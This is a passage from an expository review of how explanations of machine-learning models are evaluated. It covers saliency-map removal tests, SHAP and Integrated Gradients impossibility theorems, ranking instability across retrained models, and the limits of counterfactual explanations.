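x = (1/6) · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) + noise

Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, the software solves their equations together.

Rong and colleagues compared eight saliency methods, removing either the most important pixels first or the least important first. When they filled the removed pixels with a constant value, the two orders gave unrelated rankings of the methods, with a correlation of −0.01. A smoothed version of Integrated Gradients was worst in one order and best in the other. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61 and that method was best in both. Retraining no longer made much difference to the rankings, so they left it out,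 which cut the time for evaluating one method from more than an hour to 33 seconds.

ROAD ranks methods more consistently than grey squares do, which is a good reason to prefer it, though consistent rankings can still be wrong. Rong and colleagues also doubt that the two removal orders should rank methods identically, since a method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

### Blurry maps do better

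*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that smooth maps had an advantage, and when they smoothed their own maps, the two methods performed similarly.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this more widely by applying two simple filters, which use neither the picture nor the network, to maps from several methods. The filters improved the ROAR score in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons, and the ROAD score in 76 and 78. Filtering a map can't add information about the network, so they conclude that a better score alone is not evidence that a map contains more such information.

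When Song and colleagues removed half the pixels from bird photographs individually at random, the new network was 71 per cent accurate. When they instead removed a single random rectangle of the same total area, it was 28 per cent accurate. Blurring may bring a noisy map closer to the truth, just as it can improve a noisy photograph without adding information. But that doesn't explain this difference, because neither way of choosing pixels had anything to do with a network's reasons. A method with smooth maps should therefore have to beat random rectangles, which is much harder than beating random pixels.

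This also makes the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared less impressive. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image.

### Do the measures agree?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their approach from psychology, where researchers check the reliability of a test before trusting its results. They used one CIFAR-10 network, four saliency methods and an edge detector. One type of measure was the average fall in the class score over 100 removals, starting with either the most or the least important pixels. Another, called "faithfulness", was the correlation between the pixels' importance scores and the falls in the class score when pixels were removed one at a time.

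When Tomsett and colleagues removed the most important pixels first, gradient times input did best if the replacement was the average colour, and SHAP did best if it was a random colour. When they removed the least important pixels first, gradient times input came last and the edge detector was one of the two best. The edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and replacing these areas removes little that helps identify the object.

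They also checked whether a measure ranked the methods in the same order on every picture. Their statistic, Krippendorff's α, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random rankings, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48. Some of this variation may be real, since one method may suit frogs and another trucks. But the variation means that a method's average score over 10,000 pictures is a poor guide to the faithfulness of the map a user is looking at.

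The measures also gave conflicting results for maps from the same method. A large fall in the class score is good when the most important pixels are removed first and bad when the least important are. For SHAP, the results of the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77, so maps that did well in one order tended to do badly in the other. A likely reason is that some pictures lose their class score quickly whichever pixels are removed, in which case the measures partly reflect how fragile a picture is.

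Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration from one network, not a general finding, but later work is consistent with them. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, found that ROAR, ROAD, deletion and insertion still ranked methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, an obviously incorrect map that can score higher than leading methods on existing measures. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings by deletion and insertion depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. Binder and colleagues found that removal tests also disagree with the weight test.

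### A breast MRI classifier

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much these choices matter for a newer type of network and a medical task. They used 1,022 breast MRI samples, each showing one breast and labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", and kept 116 for testing. In their classifier, a vision transformer called DINOv3 processes the slices of each scan, and a second transformer combines the results. The classifier was only moderately good, with an accuracy of 57 per cent, and found 53 per cent of the malignant cases.

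They compared seven saliency methods. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout use the transformer's attention weights, which control how much each patch of the image draws on the others. For a given image, each produces the same map for every class. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout and GMAR combine attention weights with gradients for a particular class. The other two are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM.

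Poolpol and colleagues removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with an extremely dark value, an extremely bright value, or the darkest value in the same scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patch without replacing it. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better, for the methods that produce a separate map for each class. It includes only one of GMAR's two versions because their results are nearly identical.

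| Method | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, none of the methods seems much better than chance, and HiResCAM seems slightly worse. With attention masking, all of them clearly beat a random order. The figures in the first column suggest that the black patches ruined the prediction almost at once, wherever they were, since a three-class classifier that ignored the scan completely would have an average confidence of about 0.33.

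The ranking of saliency methods changes with the removal method, as Poolpol and colleagues stress, but the changes at the top are small. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the first two places in every column, and the differences between them are within the margin of error. Under attention masking, Gradient Attention Rollout is slightly ahead over the first 30 per cent of removals, and Grad-CAM is slightly ahead on insertion. The removal method had a much greater effect on whether the saliency methods appeared to work at all.

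The results also depended on whether the maps were specific to a class. To compare all seven methods fairly, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the gradient-based maps over the three classes. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind Last-layer Attention at 0.407. Part of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over attention maps had come from explaining a specific class.

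The maps' appearance did not reliably indicate their scores. In a malignant example, all the class-specific maps marked the lesion, yet the methods' scores differed widely. In a scan without a lesion, the maps from the two best-scoring methods looked quite different.

The study covers one task and one mediocre classifier. Poolpol and colleagues rightly argue that a map should be faithful to a weak model too, but the ranking may not hold for a stronger one. They consider attention masking the most principled form of removal because it leaves the rest of the scan unchanged. This is a sensible choice, though a network may also behave unusually when patches are missing.

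### One word for several quantities

Better ways of removing pixels would not settle every disagreement, because the measures don't all have the same target. Sarpong and Commey observe that researchers have turned faithfulness into numbers in "several inequivalent ways". Deletion concerns the order of the features. Completeness, as before, asks whether the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). ROAR asks how well a new network can do without the marked features. Infidelity compares the change that the scores predict with the change that actually happens, averaged over a chosen set of changes I:

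infidelity = average of ( I · scores − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )²

The earlier example, min(1, x₁ + x₂), shows that these can conflict. The gradient map gave scores of (0, 0) at the point (1, 1), while Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0) gave (0.5, 0.5). Lower numbers are better in every row of the table.

| Measure | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in completeness | 1 | 0 |
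| Infidelity, one input removed at a time | 0 | 0.25 |
| Infidelity, both inputs removed together | 1 | 0 |

Removing one input leaves the output unchanged, as the gradient map predicts, while Integrated Gradients predicts a fall of 0.5. Removing both lowers the output by 1, as Integrated Gradients predicts. The deletion metric can't distinguish the two maps, because each gives both inputs the same score. No pair of scores gets both infidelity rows right, since each score would have to be 0 and the two would have to add up to 1. Sarpong and Commey give a formula for the scores with the lowest infidelity under a fixed set of input changes, so the choice of changes largely determines which explanation scores best.

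*DeepFaith* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a single explanation would be optimal on ten common measures at once, including deletion, insertion and infidelity. One condition is that the measures all define the effect of removing features on the prediction in the same way. This suggests that some of the disagreement between measures would disappear if researchers agreed on that definition, but the proof doesn't establish which definition they should adopt.

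Some researchers now optimise saliency maps for the measures used to evaluate them. Schinagl and colleagues train a second network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores, and take precautions against maps that exploit pixel-level tricks. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also optimises the deletion and insertion curves. Because the scores depend on how pixels are removed, it evaluates the maps with two kinds of removal, and it adds a measure based on the smallest change that alters the predicted class. A good deletion score for such a map mainly shows that the optimisation worked. A test not used in the optimisation, such as a different kind of removal or a planted feature, would give better evidence of faithfulness.

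## What can attribution scores provably not tell us?

Measures of faithfulness conflict partly because they test different properties of the scores. Another approach is to start from what a user wants to know and work out whether the scores could ever provide that information. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach and proves that, for some ordinary questions about a prediction, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing. The theorem applies to every method that is both complete and linear, two properties that many people consider strengths.

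### Completeness and linearity

Completeness, as before, means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. SHAP's baseline is usually a whole dataset, so the general form uses an average:

Σᵢ scoreᵢ = f(x) − average of f(X) over the baseline

Linearity concerns models that are sums of simpler ones: the scores for the sum are the sums of the scores. Suppose a model adds up a separate function of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). SHAP and Integrated Gradients then both give

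scoreᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ(Xᵢ) over the baseline

Each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. The theorem covers the common version of SHAP, which fills in missing features independently of the known ones. Bilodeau and colleagues leave open whether it also covers the version that accounts for correlations between features.

### Guessing as the standard of comparison

Recourse questions and spurious-feature questions both concern the model's behaviour near the input x. A recourse question is whether a small increase in, say, income would raise the model's output. A spurious-feature question is whether the output depends on something like a watermark when the rest of the input stays roughly the same.

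A user who answers such a question from the scores is in effect running a hypothesis test. The simplest rule is to answer "yes, more income would raise the output" whenever income has a positive score. Sensitivity is the probability of answering "yes" when "yes" is correct, and specificity is the probability of answering "no" when "no" is correct. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "yes" at random 70 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, and the two add up to 1 for anyone who guesses this way, whatever the percentage.

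Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a rich enough class of models, and for any rule for reading the scores of a complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Guessing achieves the same result. Neural networks easily form a rich enough class. However, sensitivity and specificity are both worst-case figures here. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of a correct "yes" across all models in the class for which "yes" is correct, and specificity is the same for "no".

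### One score, three different slopes

A model with a single feature, f(x) = 0.75x² − x, is enough to show how the proof works. The output is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and −0.25 at the input x = 1, so any complete method must give the feature a score of −0.25. That score is the correct total change from 0 to 1, but its negative sign does not mean that increasing the feature further would lower the output. The output falls until x reaches 2/3 and then rises. At x = 1 the slope is +0.5, and increasing x to 1.1 raises the output from −0.25 to about −0.19.

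The proof changes the model far from x while leaving it unchanged nearby. Let b(x) = max(0, 1 − x/0.9), which a single ReLU unit can compute. This function is 1 at the baseline and 0 everywhere above 0.9, so adding a multiple of it to the model changes the attribution score without affecting the model around x = 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score at 1 | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
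| 0.75x² − x | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.5 |
| 0.75x² − x − 1.25 · b(x) | −1.25 | −0.25 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 0.25 − 0.5x − 0.25 · b(x) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| −0.25 + 0.25 · b(x) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The first two models behave identically near the input but have scores of opposite sign, and changing the multiple of b could produce any other score. The first, third and fourth models have the same prediction and the same score, but a small increase in the feature raises the output of one, lowers the output of another and doesn't change the output of the last.

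Suppose a user who sees a score of −0.25 answers "yes, an increase would raise the output" with probability h. "Yes" is correct for the first model, so the sensitivity is at most h, and "no" is correct for the third, so the specificity is at most 1 − h. Their sum is therefore at most 1 for any h, which proves the inequality.

Linearity extends the argument to many features. In a model that adds up one function per feature, altering one function changes only that feature's score, so two models with opposite behaviour near x can have the same score for every feature. The construction requires part of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. Otherwise, altering the model at the baseline would change the answer.

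No complete method, meaning one whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input x and at a baseline, can avoid this dependence on distant behaviour. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness is incompatible with a purely local rule under which a feature scores zero if the model ignores it near x. If a model is constant around x but has a different value at the baseline, the local rule gives every feature a score of zero, while completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference. Dropping the baseline and requiring the scores to add up to f(x) fails too, because a model that always returns 5 uses no features, so their scores would all have to be zero and still add up to 5.

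### Is the worst case a fair standard?

The theorem shows that the scores alone guarantee nothing, but it doesn't show how often a user will be wrong. One objection is that nobody trains a network to have a hidden bend in it, and the theorem doesn't rule out that such networks are rare. Both figures are worst cases, so a rule that was right about all but two of a million networks could still satisfy the inequality.

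Bilodeau and colleagues have two replies, one mathematical and one experimental. In the mathematical reply, they average over a family of simple functions, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. With a baseline distribution under which the average of Xⁿ lies between 1/2 and 1, the score has the wrong sign for 25 to 50 per cent of the family.

A case with n = 2 shows how such percentages arise. Suppose the input is 1, the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.6. The slope at the input is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The score is (a − 1) − 0.6a, or 0.4a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 2.5. When a is between 0.5 and 2.5, the feature gets a negative score even though increasing it would raise the output. About 30 per cent of draws from a standard normal distribution fall in that range. This mismatch requires only that the curve's average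 direction differ from its direction at the input, so it can occur without hidden bends. However, the researchers chose the family of functions and the baseline, so the percentages don't carry over to trained networks.

Experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset, tested how well attribution scores answered recourse and spurious-feature questions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to guessing. Simple methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input did better on some of the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

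The tabular results are good evidence that the theorem matters in practice, since the networks were trained in the ordinary way and the theorem doesn't apply to the methods that did better. The image results are harder to interpret, because the theorem can't explain why the local methods failed there as well. One possible reason is that the slopes of image networks vary so sharply between nearly identical pictures, as Smilkov and colleagues found, that even a correct slope poorly predicts the effect of a change large enough to see.

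### Small changes and smooth models

The plain gradient isn't complete, and for a small enough change it gives the correct answer to the recourse question. If the slope is +0.5, a small enough increase in the feature must raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove results of this kind and present them as an advantage of the gradient for local questions. But how small the change must be depends on the model, so an applicant who wants to know about an extra £2,000 a year can't tell from the slope whether £2,000 is small enough.

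Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, worked out which further assumptions would help. They describe the user's background knowledge as a class of models that might include the real one. The prediction at x rules out some of these models, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, the models left after the explanation can sometimes produce fewer patterns of predictions than the models that fit the prediction alone. This is a low bar, since an explanation passes even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region around x.

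If a user knows only that a model is differentiable, they can't infer anything about its predictions on other inputs from its gradient at x. For any finite sample of inputs, one can alter the model in a tiny region around x to give it any gradient there, without changing any of the sampled predictions. Limiting how steep the slope can be doesn't help, because the slope could still change abruptly from one permitted value to another, but limiting how fast the slope can change does. Suppose the slope at x = 1 is +0.5 and can change by at most 1.5 per unit. The slope must then be positive everywhere between 2/3 and 4/3, so the user knows that the model's output increases with x throughout that range.

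SHAP has a similar boundary. For decision trees of unlimited depth, its values are uninformative in this sense. They depend on the average prediction and on the model's output at inputs that share at least one feature value with x, and a deep tree can keep all of those fixed while fitting any predictions on a finite sample. A tree of depth at most K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, which are too few to fit every pattern of predictions on a large enough sample, and the SHAP values then rule out some patterns.

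Even exact SHAP scores can be uninformative about a model's predictions at other inputs. The most striking case is a model that adds up one deep tree per feature, where SHAP recovers each tree's contribution at x exactly, relative to that tree's average. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single predictions need to come with further information, such as how stable the model is around the input. They accept that the problem matters less to someone exploring data or debugging code than to someone relying on an explanation in a legal or safety-critical setting.

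It is unclear how much this helps with neural networks. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at the network's corners, so no limit on its rate of change holds everywhere, and few users know of a useful limit for smoothed versions. Günther and colleagues note that networks trained to resist small disturbances often have gradients that people can interpret, which fits their theorem. However, they proved their results for tabular data and leave images to later work.

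### When a small SHAP value does prove something

Scientists also often use SHAP to decide which features to discard. They average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and drop the features with the lowest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes a flaw in this practice and a simple way to fix it.

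In their counterexample, all the data lie on a ring in two dimensions. The model depends on both features, but the SHAP value of the first is zero at every point on the ring. SHAP combines feature values from different data points, so it also evaluates the model inside and outside the ring, where no data exist. The researchers chose the model's outputs there to cancel the first feature's influence exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues exploit the same freedom to choose outputs, and the counterexample works even with scores for every data point instead of one.

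Shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores fixes this, because it fills in the combinations missing from the ring. If a feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of this extended region, the model provably doesn't need the feature there. If its SHAP values are small on average over the shuffled data, removing the feature provably has only a small effect. The second result also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular program for approximating SHAP values, even when its approximation is poor.

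Shuffling creates rows that could never occur, and a feature may have a large average only because of its effect on those rows. The guarantee makes it safe to discard features with small averages, but a feature with a large average may still be unnecessary for real data. The guarantee also concerns whether the model needs a feature at all, so an applicant can't use it to learn what a higher income would do.

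### Asking the model directly

Someone who can run the model can answer a recourse question more simply by changing the feature and looking at the output. In the table above, the first, third and fourth models have identical scores, but one extra run of each at x = 1.1 distinguishes them, giving outputs of about −0.19, −0.30 and −0.25.

Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a general method that evaluates the model at many points around x and answers the question from the results. They prove that, with enough evaluations, this brute-force method beats guessing where complete and linear methods can't. Their bound is about 20,000 evaluations for ten features. That is practical for a small tabular model, and SHAP programs also run the model on many altered inputs. But the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is impractical for every pixel of a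 photograph.

Many questions about photographs don't require this. To find out whether a network relies on a hospital's tag, a researcher can treat the tag as a single feature and add it to some pictures, as Adebayo and colleagues did. The researcher has to think of the tag first, but the theorem doesn't rule out using a saliency map to suggest it.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

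A more recent theorem concerns what happens to scores from one trained model to the next. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their importance to a model as a whole, for example by average absolute SHAP value. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score for that model.
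- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it decides between every pair of features.

A four-line proof shows that no feature ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to the models' scores if the models have the Rashomon property, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Models have this property if, for any two features in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. A complete ranking must put one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But one of the models scores the two features in the opposite order, so the ranking contradicts that model's scores.

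Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The core result assumes only the Rashomon property. Further results, such as how unequal the scores of correlated features become in different types of model, depend on 16 axioms. During the checking, the researchers found and fixed two contradictions in the original list of axioms.

The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from its assumption that two models' scores order a pair of features differently, since no single ranking can match both. The contradiction doesn't require completeness under these definitions, because a faithful and stable ranking would have to put each feature above the other. Allowing ties avoids the contradiction only if "faithful" is relaxed to mean that a ranking never reverses the order given by the scores.

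The practical question is whether real training has the Rashomon property. Caraker and colleagues argue that it does when correlated features play interchangeable roles, because random training will almost never give them exactly equal scores and is equally likely to favour either. They acknowledge that the first step is informal. The evidence is therefore mainly experimental, and most of it comes from XGBoost, a program that builds ensembles of decision trees.

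On a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the attribution ranking in 48 per cent of comparisons between XGBoost models trained with different random seeds. Neural networks were less stable, with 380 of the 435 pairs of features changing order more than 10 per cent of the time across 20 small networks, compared with 162 pairs for XGBoost. Recomputing the SHAP values of a single network, with different samples for filling in the missing features, gave only 47 such pairs, so most of the variation came from differences between the networks. The XGBoost count is somewhat inflated because each seed also changed the test data. With a fixed test set, it fell to 102.

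This instability arises only when correlated features also matter about equally. In a set of loan records from the company Lending Club, three pairs of features had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but none was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. The paper's subtitle, which rules out such rankings "Under Collinearity", is therefore too broad. Still, 68 per cent of 77 public datasets had at least one correlated pair that changed order more than 10 per cent of the time.

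The two impossibility results are easy to confuse because they use the word "complete" differently. Bilodeau and colleagues call scores complete if they add up to the right total, while Caraker and colleagues call a ranking complete if it has no ties. Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe the earlier result as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

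More fundamentally, Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether a fixed model's scores reveal how it behaves, while Caraker and colleagues take each model's scores as given and ask whether they agree with another model's. Caraker and colleagues define faithfulness as agreement with a model's scores rather than with the model itself. An edge detector would satisfy all three of their conditions, at least if no two pixels had equal scores, because its output doesn't depend on the model.

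A ranking that changes with the seed may accurately describe models that really do differ. If one lending model relies mostly on income and a retrained version relies mostly on the ratio of debt to income, an accurate explanation should change too. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over about 25 retrained models and reporting features as tied when their averages are too close to separate. On their artificial data, this reduced changes of order to below 1 per cent, though the two tumour measurements still changed places 30 per cent of the time. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which is useful to a scientist who wants to know which features predict a disease. An applicant refused by one particular model needs an explanation of that model, which the average may not give. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting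 that model's own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning about the unstable pairs.

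## How can a valid counterfactual give the wrong reason?

The impossibility theorems for attribution scores don't apply to counterfactuals, because a valid counterfactual is a true statement about what the model does with another input. This makes it puzzling that such an explanation could be unfaithful.

A valid counterfactual can give the wrong reason because people often want to know why the model made its decision and take the counterfactual as the answer. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that other popular explanations address that question, while counterfactuals address what would have to change for the decision to be different. It adds that researchers have no clear guidelines for evaluating counterfactuals beyond checking validity. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial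 Examples*, traces much of the appeal of counterfactuals to the philosopher David Lewis, who held that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second.

### From a flip to a reason

The step from "this change would flip the output" to "this is why the model gave the output" can be written as an argument:

1. If these features were different and the rest stayed the same, the model would give a different output.
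2. Every one of these changes is needed to flip the output.
3. No other feature of the input has an equal claim to be the reason.
4. Therefore, these features are the reason for the output.

A valid counterfactual changes the prediction, but it can include changes that weren't needed if it isn't the closest one to the original input. Freiesleben imagines a woman who is refused a loan and two counterfactuals that would both get it for her and differ only in gender. If she receives the one that describes a man, her gender will look like a cause of the refusal, although changing it makes no difference.

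This mistake is easy to catch because a computer can try every smaller combination of changes. A counterfactual that changes ten features has 1,022 of them. The explanations of Fernández-Loría and colleagues avoid the mistake because they are irreducible, meaning that no feature can be dropped from them. The third line causes more trouble because it concerns features that the counterfactual leaves out.

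### Many nearest changes

In the earlier example of min(1, x₁ + x₂), the applicant at (1, 1) had a line of equally near counterfactuals, some of which changed mainly x₁ and others mainly x₂. The model treats the two inputs identically, so any difference in emphasis comes only from the search. In every counterfactual on the line, both inputs fall by more than 0.5. A user could learn this from the full set but not from a single point.

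Fernández-Loría and colleagues found a similar variety in real loan records from Lending Club. They trained a logistic regression model, which is much simpler than a neural network, on 12 features, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk of default above 23 per cent. They used averages as the typical values that replace an applicant's own.

One applicant who was refused a $28,000 loan had six explanations. The first explanation was that the loan was $16,122 above average. The other five combined a below-average income with something else, such as a short credit history. A second applicant had 15 explanations, of which only the one about the loan amount also applied to the first applicant, although SHAP had ranked the same features as most important for both. The 15 are less varied than they appear, because ten of them form five pairs that differ only in whether they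 mention the lower or upper end of the credit score range, which the data lists in separate columns.

Without changing the model or its decisions, the researchers then replaced each feature with the value they would expect for an approved applicant who was otherwise similar. Each of the two applicants now had only one explanation, that their income was about $33,000 too low. The loan amount disappeared because similar applicants had asked for almost exactly the same sum.

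Fernández-Loría and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage, since an investor and a 20-year-old student may need different comparisons. They would also list all the irreducible explanations instead of choosing one, which is the best reply to multiplicity. Listing them all works well for six explanations, but *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) found more than 100 counterfactuals per person for a common type of black-box model. There is no principled way to choose among them, and whoever chooses may have an interest in the result.

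### When either reason is enough

A complete list can still mislead if two conditions are each enough to produce the output. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, imagine a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else outright. The bank refuses Alice, who has bad credit. If she were a man, the bank would check her credit and still refuse her. If her credit were good, the bank would refuse her without looking at it. An auditor who changed one feature at a time would find that neither gender nor credit changed the decision.

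Philosophers usually speak of overdetermination when two sufficient causes both operate, and of preemption when one acts first and keeps the other from operating. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) proposes formal definitions because the exact meaning of both terms has remained elusive. Alice's case is preemption, since the bank never looked at her credit.

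A counterfactual search would have to change both features, and the resulting explanation would be that a man with good credit would have got the loan. This explanation is valid and irreducible, but Alice's credit score played no part in the decision. So even when every change is needed to flip the output, some of the changed features may not have caused the original output.

Urbaniak and colleagues identify gender as the cause by using the theory of actual causality, which involves changing a possible cause while holding selected facts about the case fixed. One such fact is that Alice, who never had a credit check, did not fail one. A man who had not failed a credit check would have received the loan, so her gender was the cause.

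This reasoning requires knowing the order of the bank's checks. Suppose a second bank checks everyone's credit first and rejects women only afterwards. It would make the same decision as the first bank about every possible applicant, so no counterfactual input could distinguish the two. But the second bank would have refused Alice because of her credit. Urbaniak and colleagues propose a scoring method that gets Alice's case right, but it needs a causal model of the decision process.

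Tests of inputs and outputs can at least recover a feature that overdetermination has hidden. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, calls a feature's value a counterfactual cause if changing it alone flips the output. It is an actual cause if changing it flips the output once some other features have changed too, provided that those other changes don't flip it by themselves. If the smallest such set contains k other features, then

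responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

In Bertossi's example, a classifier gives the input (1, 0, 0, 1) the label 0. Changing the first value alone flips the label, so that value's responsibility is 1. Changing the second value affects the label only once the third and fourth have changed, so its responsibility is 1/3, provided no smaller set of changes is enough. A search for the nearest counterfactual would report only the first value.

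Alice's gender and credit would each have a responsibility of 1/2. These scores correct the auditor's conclusion that neither mattered, but they don't single out her gender. Bertossi also notes that the score is intractable to compute in general, even when every feature has only two possible values.

### Flips that nobody can see

The smallest change to an image that flips a model's output is often invisible to people. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a model misclassify it. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name" because the same kind of search finds both. They warned that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and that a counterfactual should describe a world that is possible as well as close.

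Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two kinds of search give identical results. Suppose that a model is linear near the input x, with slopes w, and that its decision changes where the score f is zero. The nearest point on that boundary is

x − ( f(x) / ‖w‖² ) · w

DeepFool, a standard adversarial attack, takes this step. Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual search ends at the same point if it uses straight-line distance and reaches a target score of zero.

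The formula also shows why the nearest flip is visible in a loan application but not in a photograph. Suppose the score is −1 and every slope has a size of 0.1. With ten inputs, each has to change by 1, the whole range of a feature that runs from 0 to 1. With the roughly 50,000 pixels of a typical photograph, each has to change by only 0.0002.

Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared the methods on neural networks trained on tables of personal data, one to predict people's incomes and another to predict whether to release defendants on bail. Feature rankings based on the changes found by DeepFool and by the counterfactual search were nearly the same, with average correlations of 0.93 for the income data and 0.97 for the bail data. This similarity doesn't show that decision makers who issue counterfactuals are tricking their own models, a possibility Pawelczyk and colleagues raise. An attack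 that looks for the smallest change will find something close to the nearest counterfactual, and in a table with a few meaningful columns, that change may involve a feature that ought to matter.

Freiesleben argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different concepts, even though one search can find both. An adversarial example must be misclassified but only needs to be fairly close to the original input, while a counterfactual must be as close as possible and may be classified rightly or wrongly. A perfect classifier would therefore have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that looks much like a given 3, but no adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard the two as formally equivalent and attribute the difference to meaning, since people can describe a change in income in words but not a change in thousands of pixels. Freiesleben replies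 that researchers have produced meaningful counterfactuals for images and adversarial examples for tabular data, so the type of input can't be what separates the two.

Neither account implies that invisible noise is an unfaithful explanation. The noise does flip the output, and whether the new label is correct depends on what the image shows, not on the model's reasons. How much the noise reveals about those reasons depends on why adversarial examples exist, which is still disputed. According to one view, which Freiesleben attributes to Ilyas and colleagues, networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people don't use. The noise would then faithfully show what the network responds to, though nobody could interpret it. According to another view, the noise moves the image just outside the region that the training data covers, where the network's answers are unreliable. It would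 then reveal little about why the network classified the original image as it did.

### Where the search happens to stop

So far, the search has always found the nearest counterfactual, but in a neural network it may return a more distant one. Gradient search moves the input in small steps that improve the result, and it stops at a local minimum, a point that no small step can improve.

Suppose a model uses one feature and approves applicants who score at least 1. An applicant with a feature value of 0 scores 0.5. As the feature increases, the score rises steadily and reaches 1 at a feature value of 3. As the feature decreases, the score dips slightly until the feature is −0.05, then rises and reaches 1 at −1. If the penalty for distance is small, a search that starts from 0 will go up to 3, while one that starts from −0.1 will go down to −1. Both results are valid, but they require changes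 in opposite directions, and the first is three times as far away as necessary.

*Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) lists several other settings that can lead to a different local minimum, including the step size, the stopping rule and the weight on distance. Methods that don't use gradients often involve chance too, because they sample points or select candidates at random. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) reports that, for networks that classify graphs such as diagrams of molecules, plain gradient descent can get trapped near the original graph, which favours small, local edits. It proposes adding a little random noise at the start so that the search explores more varied changes. Some of the resulting counterfactuals still failed to flip the label or did not resemble real data.

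*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) measures how much the counterfactual moves when the input changes slightly:

instability = average of d( CF(x), CF(x̃) ) over slightly altered inputs x̃

Here CF(x) is the counterfactual for x and d is a measure of distance. The value can be high even with a perfect search. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, describe neighbouring inputs whose counterfactuals differ because each input is closest to a different part of the model's boundary. A method that gave every input the same explanation would be perfectly stable, even if that explanation were wrong.

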